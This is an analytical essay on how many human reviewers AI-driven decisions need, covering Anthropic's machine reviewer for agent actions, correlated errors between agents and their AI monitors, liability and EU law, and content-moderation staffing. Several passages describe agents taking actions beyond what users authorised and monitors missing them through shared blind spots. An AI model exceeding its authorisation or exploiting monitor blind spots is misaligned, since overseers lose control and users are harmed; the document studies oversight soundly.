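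Reducing false alarms usually means missing more real dangers. Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages, a quick filter that blocks when in doubt and a slower stage that reasons about what the filter flags. On 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, Anthropic found that the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent and the two stages together only 0.4 per cent. But on a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, adding the slower stage raised the share that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent. Because the sample is small, the true share for the two stages could be anywhere between roughly 9 and 30 per cent. In the worked case, the slower stage would cut the staff needed from nearly 900 to just over 40, but raise the number of dangerous actions missed each day from about 7 to 17.

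Another way to save human time is to keep most flags away from people. When the reviewer in Claude Code blocks an action, the agent normally receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the task. The system stops and turns to the user only after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. A false alarm then takes one more attempt by the agent instead of five minutes of a person's time. If one flag in 20 reached a person, the company in the worked case could manage with five staff instead of 105. However, the staff would no longer see most of the blocks, and would have to sample those as well to learn whether the reviewer was stopping the right actions.

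All these figures assume that nearly every decision is harmless. The prospects are worse for difficult work that software often gets wrong. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated how confident it was. A simple rule accepted the verdicts above a certain confidence and passed the others to a clinician, so that

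reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts + share escalated × accuracy of clinicians

The researchers used half the questions to choose the threshold that met a target with the least review by clinicians, allowing a margin of five percentage points, and the other half to test it. They assumed that clinicians would be right 90 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 kept 70.4 per cent of the questions and was right on about 84 per cent of those. With clinicians answering the rest, the combined accuracy would be 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.9, or 85.6 per cent.

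Even with a target of only 76 per cent, 14 of the 16 agents had to send between 21 and 68 per cent of cases to people. Of the other two, one failed the test and one passed only by sending every case. GPT-5.4 was about as accurate as Sonnet 5 when working alone, but it needed clinicians for 39.2 per cent of cases, compared with 29.6 per cent for Sonnet 5, because its stated confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes. With a target of 85 per cent, every agent needed help with more than 90 per cent of cases. This result is mostly due to the assumptions, because the added margin raised the rule's target to 90 per cent, which only the clinicians could reach.

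An organisation that escalates a fixed 30 per cent of cases needs fewer reviewers than one that checks every case, but it still needs ten times as many reviewers when volume rises tenfold. A small team can keep up with rising volume only if the escalated share keeps falling, which requires more accurate agents or a better way to detect when they are wrong.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

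Catalini and colleagues expect machine reviewers to create false confidence, and an example shows how shared blind spots can do this. Two systems each give a yes or no on the same 1,000 insurance claims, and each is wrong on 100 of them. A person reviews the claims on which the systems disagree, and the company accepts the systems' answers on the rest.

If the errors are independent, the checking system is wrong on a tenth of the claims that the other system got wrong. Both are then wrong on 10 claims, which go through unnoticed, and people have to settle 180 disagreements. If the checking system instead shares half of the other's errors, both are wrong on 50 claims and they disagree on only 100. The company would see agreement between its systems rise from 82 to 90 per cent and its reviewers' workload fall by almost half, while undetected errors rose fivefold.

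Research on language models suggests that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. The overlap was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and it was also higher for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

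Better models can leave fewer errors undetected even if they share a larger proportion of their errors. If the two systems in the example improved until each was wrong on 40 claims, and shared three-quarters of those errors instead of half, both would be wrong on 30 claims rather than 50. The danger is that the company would assume the errors were independent and expect fewer than two such claims.

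The evidence so far for using a different kind of model to do the checking is discouraging. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models at grading work against set criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at higher effort settings, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other improved the results only slightly. A decision model from a second company showed much the same pattern. Some of these shared errors may not be real errors, because the study counted departures from human graders, who sometimes disagreed with each other. Even so, a company that buys its agent and its reviewer from different suppliers can't assume that the two will make different errors.

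What the reviewer sees can also matter. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. This removes one source of error that the reviewer and the agent could share, but leaves others. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, which looks much like the agent's original mistake.

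Planted tests, like the fictional threats shown to X-ray screeners, measure the overlap, so nobody has to assume there is none. By the rule of three, if the reviewer stops all of 100 independent test actions, its miss rate for actions of that kind is below about 3 per cent. It helps if outsiders write the tests. The safety company Apollo Research wrote some for Anthropic and withheld a separate set from it. After Anthropic used the shared examples to strengthen the reviewer, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks in the hidden set that it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught.

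These tests need repeating because a reviewer that caught 89 per cent of one model's dangerous actions may catch fewer of its successor's. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported for the UK AI Security Institute in December that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than the institute had expected.

Planted tests cover only the dangers that someone has thought of, so people also have to audit actions that the reviewer let through. Random checks are unlikely to find the dangerous ones. In the worked case with a false-flag rate of 0.1 per cent, 11 dangerous actions a day lie among about 999,000 unflagged ones, and 3,000 random checks have a 3 per cent chance of finding any of them. Suppose, though, that the riskiest 1 per cent of actions, such as those that delete data or move money, contain 8 of the 11.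 If the auditors draw their 3,000 checks from those 10,000 actions, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 94 per cent. The company has to choose this group by what an action could do, because the machine reviewer would rank the dangers it cannot recognise among the safest cases. Human auditors also miss dangers. In Anthropic's test, people caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer allowed.

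At five minutes each, the audit's 3,000 checks would occupy 31 people a day, in addition to the 11 who handle flags. If the volume grew tenfold and the rates stayed the same, 3,000 checks would still have about a 91 per cent chance of finding a dangerous action, but handling the flags would take 113 people.

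## The view that staffing follows law and liability

People who hold the third view think the number of people a company hires for oversight depends mainly on who pays for mistakes. The company whose AI agents take ten million actions a day could hire the 113 people it needs to handle its machine reviewer's flags, or it could hire 20 and leave most of the flags unread.

### When another reviewer is worth the wage

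In the simplest version of the argument, a company keeps hiring reviewers until one more would cost as much as that person saves it:

wage = share of the harm the company pays for × harm the last reviewer prevents

Suppose a reviewer costs an insurer $60,000 a year. Reviewers take the riskiest claims first, so each additional reviewer prevents less harm. The first prevents $1.2 million of harm a year, the second half as much as the first, the third a third as much as the first, and so on. If the insurer paid for all the harm its software did, it would hire 20 reviewers, because the twentieth would prevent $60,000 of harm a year, the same amount as the reviewer's cost.

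But most of the harm from a wrongly refused claim falls on the customer, who pays the bill or goes without treatment. If the insurer bears 10 per cent of the harm, through lost business and the cost of handling complaints, it hires only two reviewers. The other 18 would cost $1.08 million a year and prevent about $2.5 million of harm, but save the insurer only about $250,000.

Now suppose a new law entitles customers to full compensation, and 40 per cent of those harmed claim it. The insurer pays for its original 10 per cent plus 40 per cent of the remaining 90, a total of 46 per cent. It therefore hires nine reviewers. If only 5 per cent claimed, the share of patients Cigna expected to contest a denial, it would still hire only two.

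The regulator can fine the insurer only for errors it finds. If it finds one error in 20 and sets the fine equal to the harm, the insurer's expected share of the harm rises by five percentage points, enough to justify hiring one more reviewer. To get all 20 reviewers hired, the regulator would have to set the fine at 18 times the harm.

| Rule | Share of harm the insurer pays for | Reviewers hired | Harm prevented a year |
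|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2 | $1.8 million |
| Fine equal to the harm, 1 error in 20 found | 15% | 3 | $2.2 million |
| Compensation, 40% of those harmed claim | 46% | 9 | $3.4 million |
| Fine of 18 times the harm, 1 error in 20 found | 100% | 20 | $4.3 million |

Volume still matters in this model. If the number of claims doubles and the software makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rate, the number of risky claims also doubles, and the insurer hires about twice as many reviewers under any of these rules (an elasticity of about 1). Liability can matter more because it can change suddenly. The compensation law more than quadruples the number of reviewers while the number of claims stays the same.

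By contrast, if the insurer owes a flat penalty for having no human review, and nothing for individual errors, it needs only enough staff to avoid the penalty. It has no reason to add more if claims rise tenfold.

Liability also doesn't have to lead to hiring. If the insurer halved its software's error rate, each reviewer would prevent half as much harm, and even an insurer that paid for all the harm its errors caused would stop hiring at ten reviewers. The insurer could also make compensation harder to claim, which would save money without preventing any harm.

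### Whether any law sets a number

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents or national law permits the decision. In these cases, the person can usually ask for a human to step in afterwards.

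Read literally, the article stops applying as soon as a person clicks "approve". The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). According to a law firm's summary, Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the review must be meaningful and not "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data thoroughly.

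If regulators enforced that test strictly, labour would have to grow with volume. An insurer that makes ten million decisions a month and spends half an hour reviewing each one would need nearly 42,000 reviewers, each working 120 hours a month. If it relied on an exception instead, and one customer in 1,000 asked for a human, it would need 42. The difference gives companies a strong reason to use the exceptions, or to make their reviews as quick as regulators will tolerate.

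It is unclear how quick that is. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Seven called for "meaningful" human input, but none of the seven defined it precisely. Some guidance treats decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often, but, as with VioGén, frequent agreement may only mean the software is usually right.

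Article 22 may change. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi (2026), the European Commission proposed moving away from a prohibition that has limited exceptions, but a draft compromise between member states left that proposal out. The wider reform was still under negotiation in June, when Barczentewicz (2026) criticised it in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*.

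The EU's AI Act goes into more detail about the overseers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks", but the article doesn't specify how many people that requires. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but remains free to organise its own resources.

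Article 14 does set a minimum number of reviewers for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The labour therefore has to grow with the number of matches acted on, unless each confirmation gets quicker. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities on the grounds that the rule is disproportionate.

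These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. Legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and unfinished national arrangements.

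Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply. A private company whose system is in use before the duties start must comply only if it later changes the design significantly. The amendments also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language, along with their qualifications and training. They must also involve "appropriately qualified staff" when users complain about a removal. A platform can meet the reporting duty with three moderators for a language or with 300. Publishing the figures therefore affects hiring only if regulators, advertisers or users react to them.

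In the model, organisations hire because they must pay automatically for each wrong decision. None of these laws imposes such a payment. The Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive because it is difficult to prove in court that an AI system caused harm. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties and human oversight, reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025 and has no successor planned. It argues that, until late 2027, only contracts can settle whether a system's human fallback is real. People harmed by a decision can still sue under existing law, but they have to prove their case.

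Preparations for the AI Act suggest that a general duty may achieve little without such pressure. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, observes that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it satisfies Article 26. A team can nominally comply this way without adding any review time.

### Why more reviewers may not be enough

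Even a company that hires generously may get poor oversight. The EDPS lists twelve common assumptions that it considers wrong:

- About the technology: that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person.
- About people working with machines: that automation does not influence human judgement; that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it; that reviewers have the authority to decide; that people and machines work better together; that reviewers have suitable means to override the system; that explanations improve oversight; and that oversight can make up for a system's defects.
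- About the reviewers: that they know what to do, are able to do it and have intentions that fit the role.

Hiring more staff helps with only a few of the obstacles to human oversight. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Hiring more advisers would have eased the workload but not changed the managers' instructions.

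The EDPS also cites an experiment in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions with an AI system's help. They were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than discriminatory ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This supports the third view. If reviewers look after their employer's interests, a law that makes the employer pay for wrongful refusals may change how many reviewers there are and also what they look for, which headcounts don't measure.

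### Whether a duty to have overseers does harm

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes how US policymakers are also adopting human review as the default safeguard for AI in government. Green thinks such mandates can leave people worse off than no mandate. He argues that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for example, believed a facial recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they were. US judges do override algorithms that recommend releasing defendants before trial, but often to detain people who could safely have gone home.

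Green also argues that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes faulty systems look acceptable and moves the blame to junior staff. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the software vendors and the police chief blamed poor detective work, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

In the hiring model, shifting blame in this way lowers the share of harm that an organisation pays for. If a reviewer's signature protected the insurer from compensation claims, its share would fall from 46 per cent back to 10 per cent. The insurer would then have reason to keep two careful reviewers, plus as many signatories as it needed. A mandate could thus raise headcount while reducing real checking. *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (Goldenfein, 2026) likewise describes oversight rules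 as a tool managers use to balance compliance and efficiency and to distribute liability.

Green would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before adopting it, provide evidence that any planned human oversight works, and give the public a chance to reject it. Much of the labour would then take place before the algorithm is used for any decisions.

Defenders of mandates reply that Green's evidence mostly concerns badly arranged oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) argues that overseers can be effective if they have the power to intervene, enough understanding of the system, control over their own actions and suitable intentions. It finds that the AI Act reflects most of these conditions. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff caught many of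 the algorithm's errors.

The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) describes an even more favourable case. In a study of more than 32,000 medical scans, radiologists overrode an AI tool about 2 per cent of the time and were right in nearly nine out of ten disagreements, correcting over 500 scans. But these were specialists doing a familiar task, and the figures leave out errors that both the radiologist and the software made.

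A person in the process may also be useful for reasons other than accuracy. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list several in *Humans in the Loop*, including keeping a service running when software fails, treating people with dignity, giving them someone to hold accountable and slowing a process down. They still want regulators to consider the whole system of people and machines instead of just requiring a human somewhere in it.

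Both sides therefore reject a rule that an organisation can satisfy with a signature. They disagree about whether legislators can write a better one. The AI Act tries to do so by listing the competences overseers need, but it does not require an organisation to show that its overseers catch errors. A duty to test reviewers with planted errors and publish the results would come closer to what both sides want. An organisation that failed the test would have to give its reviewers more time, better tools or more colleagues.

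### Steps up and steps down

If staffing follows liability, it should jump after a scandal or a new rule and fall when the pressure eases. Suppose the insurer's claims grow by 10 per cent in the year the compensation law takes effect, and it goes from two reviewers to ten, an elasticity of 40. The next year claims grow by another 10 per cent, but parliament repeals the law and the insurer goes back to two reviewers, an elasticity of −8. Over the two years the elasticity is zero, so someone who compared only the start and the end would wrongly conclude that staffing had not responded to anything.

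Testing this view therefore requires yearly staffing figures, whether for the moderators whom platforms hired and later cut, the officials who returned to benefits agencies after scandals, or the model validators at US banks under the supervisory guidance SR 11-7 and SR 26-2. Even a clear jump in staffing can be ambiguous, because a scandal often follows a surge in automated decisions. The Australian debt notices caused an outcry partly because there were so many of them, so staff hired afterwards could have been a late response to volume.

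The delay to the AI Act offers a cleaner test, since companies will not wait for the new dates to use AI. If law drives staffing, European employers and lenders should put off hiring overseers until late 2027 and then hire many at once, whereas the number of overseers should already be rising if staffing follows the volume of automated decisions.

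## Does staffing rise with volume? Content moderation

The largest social media platforms are among the few organisations that publish counts of both their moderators and their decisions. The EU figures go back only to 2023 and platforms have changed what they count, but the trend at TikTok is clear. Between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, the number of TikTok users in the EU rose by about a quarter, while the number of moderators fell by about two-fifths.

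### How a platform moderates a post

When someone posts a photograph on Instagram, software examines it first. Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) describes three kinds of tool. Rate limits catch bots by restricting how fast an account can act. Matching tools look for copies of material that Meta has already found to break its rules. AI models estimate how likely a new post is to break the rules, and may then leave it alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a human reviewer.

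Software ranks posts for human review by how serious the possible violation is, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules, rather than by when they arrived.

If Meta removes the photograph, the user can complain and Meta will look at the decision again. A user who is still unhappy can go to court or to a certified outside dispute body, whose decisions don't bind Meta. Someone who reported a post that Meta left up can also complain.

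An automatic removal may get no human review unless the user complains, so users do part of the oversight labour without pay. In the first half of 2025, Instagram's EU users filed about 1.5 million complaints about removed content and 11.9 million about closed accounts. If each complaint took two minutes, users spent about 446,000 hours on them, as much time as 620 moderators would spend over those six months if each reviewed for 120 hours a month.

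Some moderators check the software instead of individual posts. Before Meta lets a new tool act, it runs the tool in the background and asks reviewers to assess what the tool would have done. According to X's *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September 2024, X has people examine a test sample item by item before launching an automated rule.

### The hiring wave and the cuts

In May 2017, after people had broadcast violence and suicides on Facebook, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would add 3,000 reviewers to the 4,500 it already had. By 2024, according to Social Media Today, Meta counted about 15,000 reviewers worldwide among 40,000 people working on safety and security. The number of reviewers had more than tripled in seven years, growing much faster than the number of Facebook users.

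Twitter, now X, cut around 80 per cent of all staff after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. Its first report under the Digital Services Act listed 2,294 moderators, according to the Daily Dot. By mid-2024 the company had 1,275.

In October 2024, TikTok reported 6,354 moderators in the EU for the first half of the year, up from 6,287 at the end of 2023 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). The same month, a Dutch newspaper reported that TikTok was laying off 300 moderators in Amsterdam. By December the EU total had fallen to 5,807, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*, and it kept falling through 2025.

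Meta made its cuts later. Social Media Today reported that the company had about 7,700 EU moderators in its March 2026 report and about 5,900 in the next one, after announcing plans to replace moderators with AI systems.

### Whether staff kept pace with users

TikTok's staffing figures can be compared with its number of users, a rough proxy for the number of posts its software has to judge. The table combines counts from Kroet, Mobile Marketing Reads and Social Media Today with a 2023 baseline from *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025).

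| Period | EU users | EU moderators | Users per moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–September 2023 | 135.9 million | 5,827 | 23,300 |
| First half of 2024 | 150 million | 6,354 | 23,600 |
| December 2024 | not available | 5,807 | not available |
| Second half of 2025 | 178 million | 3,674 | 48,400 |
| First half of 2026 | 189 million | 3,738 | 50,600 |

Up to the first half of 2024, staff grew by 9 per cent and users by 10 per cent, an elasticity of about 0.9. If the two staff counts cover the same kinds of staff, TikTok's staffing almost kept pace with its users. Over the next two years staff fell by 41 per cent while users rose by 26 per cent, an elasticity of about −1.6. In the latest half-year the number of moderators rose slightly, by 64, an elasticity of about 0.3.

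Removals are a more direct measure of decisions, but TikTok's figures are not comparable across the whole period. TikTok removed about 19 million items in the first half of 2024. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives 27.8 million for the first half of 2025, and the next report gave 112 million. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* attributes at least part of the jump to comments, which TikTok included for the first time. In the first half of 2026 TikTok removed about 104 million items, 94.1 per cent of them by software without human review.

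Ignoring the break makes removals appear to rise by 447 per cent in two years and gives an elasticity of −0.09, which is much closer to zero than −1.6 even though the cut in staff is the same. For a given cut in staff, faster growth in volume brings the elasticity closer to zero, so the number of users per moderator is easier to interpret.

Meta's staff fell by 23 per cent between its two 2026 reports, while the combined EU users of Facebook and Instagram rose by about 2 per cent, based on the earlier figures collected by Trujillo and colleagues. The resulting elasticity of −13 is large in size mostly because the number of users changed so little, but staffing clearly did not rise with user numbers.

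Staffing may have followed the number of posts platforms act against rather than the number users publish. In January 2025 Meta announced changes to allow more speech on its platforms. Digitalt Ansvar, a Danish organisation, found that Meta reduced the amount of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74 per cent during that year, according to the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*. A platform that chooses to remove fewer posts can cut staff and still have as many moderators per removal, even though users post just as much.

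X's moderator count fell by 44 per cent between its first report and the middle of 2024. Its reported EU users fell by about 48 per cent, from about 126 million in 2023 to 65 million in late 2025. The ratio of the two falls is about 0.9, but this is weak evidence that X kept staff in line with its audience, because the periods differ and X's moderators work on posts from the whole world.

YouTube's figures are even harder to use. Papaevangelou and Votta list 1,974 moderators for the first half of 2023. In the second half of 2025, YouTube reported 6,024 moderators who work in no particular language and, as Trujillo and colleagues note, gave no context for the number. YouTube may have tripled its staff or started counting people who work on videos from outside Europe. Meta's EU count also rose, from 1,362 in 2023 to more than 7,900 in early 2025, but the later count includes over 5,000 Spanish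 and Portuguese speakers, whose teams handle content from around the world.

Comparing platforms over the same period avoids breaks in the data over time. Papaevangelou and Votta analysed 439 million moderation decisions that eight platforms sent to the EU's database between September 2023 and January 2024. Their counts of decisions and staff give about 330 decisions per moderator at LinkedIn, 40,000 at TikTok and 79,000 at Meta. Even allowing for differences in what platforms count, staffing was far from proportional to decisions. TikTok automated most of its decisions but had the most moderators of the eight, so heavier automation did not go with a smaller team.

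### Languages with few moderators or none

A platform can also lose language expertise while its total number of moderators rises. TikTok's total rose by 67 between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, but Kroet's breakdown shows that the number of moderators for English fell from 2,334 to 1,498 and the number for German from 837 to 597. Moderators who work in no particular language, reviewing things such as photographs and profiles, increased from 413 to 1,508. TikTok had six moderators for Estonian, eight for Croatian and none for Maltese or Irish.

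For the first half of 2025, Meta listed 635 reviewers for German, 23 for Danish, three each for Estonian and Latvian, one for Maltese and none for Irish. Another 4,600 people around the world review material such as nudity, for which language matters less.

X had the thinnest language coverage. Of its 1,275 moderators, 1,117 had English as their main working language. Even counting secondary languages, it listed no moderators for 12 of the EU's 24 official languages, including Dutch, Swedish and Romanian. In its first report, it had listed one Dutch speaker, for a country with nine million users. About a third of its moderators had been in their current role for less than a year.

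Small languages need fewer moderators, so *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared each language's moderator count with estimates of how much people post in it. It found that smaller platforms left millions of EU users without any moderator for their national language. Across platforms, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had far fewer moderators per unit of content than English.

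Meta's overturn rates for Instagram, the share of automatic actions in each language that it later reversed, give limited evidence of whether this affects accuracy. The rate was 22.1 per cent for Danish and 21.3 per cent for Dutch, compared with 7.1 per cent for German and 6.1 per cent for Spanish. These figures are consistent with software making more mistakes where fewer people can correct and train it. But Maltese, with one reviewer, had a rate of 9.1 per cent, and Irish, with none, had a rate of 9.9 per cent. A low rate may also mean that few users complained or that nobody who handled the complaint could read the post.

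### How long a decision takes

None of these platforms' reports includes the time a moderator spends on a post. They give turnaround times, which include the wait before review. Meta's median of 0.9 hours to decide a complaint, for example, is counted from when the complaint was made. The Guardian reported in 2017 that Facebook's moderators often had about ten seconds to decide, and moderators have since described daily quotas, but there are no comparable figures for later years.

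The published counts give only an upper limit on the average time moderators spend on each post. If each of TikTok's 3,738 moderators reviews for 120 hours a month, the team has about 2.7 million hours in half a year, or 26 minutes for each of the roughly six million items that software did not remove by itself. Moderators also look at posts that they decide to leave up, handle complaints and label examples for training, so the real time is shorter. The published figures aren't enough to calculate how much shorter, and TikTok could halve the time per post without changing them.

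### How many removals are wrong

For the second half of 2025, TikTok reported that software carried out 93.8 per cent of its 112 million removals without human review and that 97.6 per cent of these automatic decisions were correct, according to Social Media Today. The number of wrong removals follows directly:

112 million × 0.938 × 0.024 ≈ 2.5 million

TikTok's automated systems made nearly 14,000 mistaken removals a day in the EU alone. TikTok could have had a person check all 105 million automatic removals. At 30 seconds each, this would have taken about 1,200 moderators, a third of the team, and they would have found a mistake in about one removal out of 42. Thirty seconds may be too short for some videos but is enough for many comments.

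The 97.6 per cent is the software's precision, the share of its removals that were right. Precision does not account for harmful posts that the software missed. Recall does, because it is the share of all violations that the software caught. Trujillo and colleagues list TikTok's recall as 93.8 per cent, the same as its share of automatic removals. If TikTok uses that share as its recall, it counts a violation as missed only when a moderator removed it, and leaves out any that nobody noticed.

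Many platforms prefer to quote accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave a post up. A platform can miss half of all violations and still have almost perfect accuracy. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100 per cent, a precision of 96 per cent and a recall of 52 per cent. Suppose a million posts include 1,000 that break the rules. Software with Facebook's precision and recall would catch 520 of them, miss 480 and wrongly remove about 22 other posts. It would make 502 mistakes in a million decisions, so its accuracy would be 99.95 per cent, which rounds to 100.

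The platforms calculate all these figures themselves, and other numbers they publish suggest more errors. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That is 4.8 per cent of removals, twice the error rate TikTok reported for automatic decisions in the EU. However, the two figures cover different regions and kinds of content, and some videos may have been reinstated for reasons other than error. Meta reported precision of 96 or 97 per cent in the EU in late 2025, but its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91 per cent for Facebook and 92 per cent for Instagram worldwide.

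### Why platforms reverse so many of the decisions users appeal

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. This can be consistent with TikTok's error rate of 2.4 per cent, which is a share of all automatic removals rather than of appealed decisions. For example, if users had appealed against 5 million of TikTok's 105 million automatic removals and won 30 per cent of the time, TikTok would have reversed 1.5 million (1.4 per cent of the removals), fewer than the 2.5 million errors that its 2.4 per cent rate implies.

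Instagram's figures for the first half of 2025 show the same gap in real data.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Complaints | Restored | Share of complaints | Share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 6.83 million | 289,000 | 65,000 | 22% | 0.9% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 1.70 million | 364,000 | 215,000 | 59% | 12.7% |
| Hateful conduct | 1.44 million | 217,000 | 35,000 | 16% | 2.4% |
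| All removals | 14.31 million | 1.49 million | 559,000 | 37% | 3.9% |

Meta restored content after 37 per cent of complaints, but the restored content was under 4 per cent of everything it removed. These shares are approximate because a few complaints concern removals from earlier periods. People are more likely to complain when they think the platform was wrong, so appealed decisions are wrong more often than average, and the 37 per cent figure greatly overstates the error rate for all removals.

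But the true error rate is probably higher than 3.9 per cent, since not everyone with a good case complains. The Commission has also made a preliminary finding that Meta's system for challenging decisions does not comply with the law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. If Meta's worldwide precision of 92 per cent applied to these 14.3 million removals, about 1.1 million were wrong, and Meta restored only about half of those.

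The average also depends heavily on spam, which made up almost half of the removals and which Meta rarely restored. Meta restored at least one in eight of the items it removed for nudity. Someone who posts medical or artistic images therefore faces a much greater risk of wrongful removal than the overall rate suggests.

### What outside reviewers found

Platforms review complaints about their own decisions, so cases that reach an independent body are a useful check on them. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026, when the centre received more than 24,000 disputes about platforms including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The centre examined the content in about 2,900 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of them. It disagreed in 52 per cent of cases where the platform had removed content and 63 per cent where the platform had left up a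 reported post, rising to 70 per cent where the post had been reported as hate speech.

These cases come from people determined enough to go to an outside body, so they too overstate how often platforms are wrong. They are useful because they include posts that platforms wrongly left up, which a count of reversed removals omits. If a platform cut its staff and removed fewer posts, its wrongful removals would fall while the number of harmful posts it missed would rise.

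In another 7,378 cases, most of them about suspended accounts, the platform did not supply the content, and the centre decided for the user by default. Users sent the centre more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but it obtained the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. It disagreed with the platform in 35 per cent of those, a lower rate than for posts, though platforms may not have supplied content for a representative selection of cases. Outsiders know least about whether suspensions are right, even though losing an account is usually worse than losing a post.

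Even when a user wins a dispute, the platform may not implement the decision. In the first half of 2025, Meta received 241 decisions about Instagram from outside bodies, and 195 went against it. Meta reported that it had implemented the decisions in 23 per cent of disputes.

### The case for fewer moderators

Platforms argue that automation removes harmful material faster. TikTok reported removing 94.8 per cent of violating content within 24 hours, according to Social TV, and said its systems free safety teams to focus on appeals and fast-moving events. Papaevangelou and Votta's data support the claim about speed. Manual detection on TikTok and YouTube was associated with much longer delays, and the median delay was more than 30 days for decisions that TikTok applied only in France. Correctly removing a video after a month does little good if most of its eventual viewers have already watched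 it.

Platforms also say software is more consistent, and TikTok describes its enforcement as improving in both precision and consistency. Two moderators may disagree about the same joke, whereas a model applies the same threshold to every copy and so repeats any mistake on every copy. Papaevangelou and Votta found that platforms applied 99 per cent of decisions uniformly across the EU or the wider European Economic Area, although what is illegal and what counts as an insult vary from country to country.

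The best argument for automating moderation may be the welfare of the moderators. Meta acknowledges that reviewers sometimes have to view graphic material and says that it offers them counselling. Software that recognises a known video of a killing spares someone from watching it again. But the benefit goes mainly to people who no longer do the job. If software handles the easy cases and ranks the rest by severity, the remaining moderators may spend more of each shift on distressing posts.

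There is also some evidence that the software has become better at finding harmful posts. Social Media Today reported that TikTok's automated detection of violations involving mental and behavioural health rose from 49 to 90 per cent between 2023 and the first half of 2025, and of those involving youth safety from 38 to 77 per cent. The number of TikTok moderators fell by 26 per cent over the same period.

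### What the cuts say about the three views

TikTok's accuracy and precision figures don't show whether the moderators who left had been catching mistakes that now go through. The company reported an accuracy of 99.1 per cent in 2024 and 99.2 per cent in early 2025, and then a precision of 97.6 per cent, which is a different measure. People who think a few overseers are enough would expect staff to fall as the software improves, and would count the rise in detection as support, but they have no error rate that someone outside the company has measured in the same way before and after the cuts.

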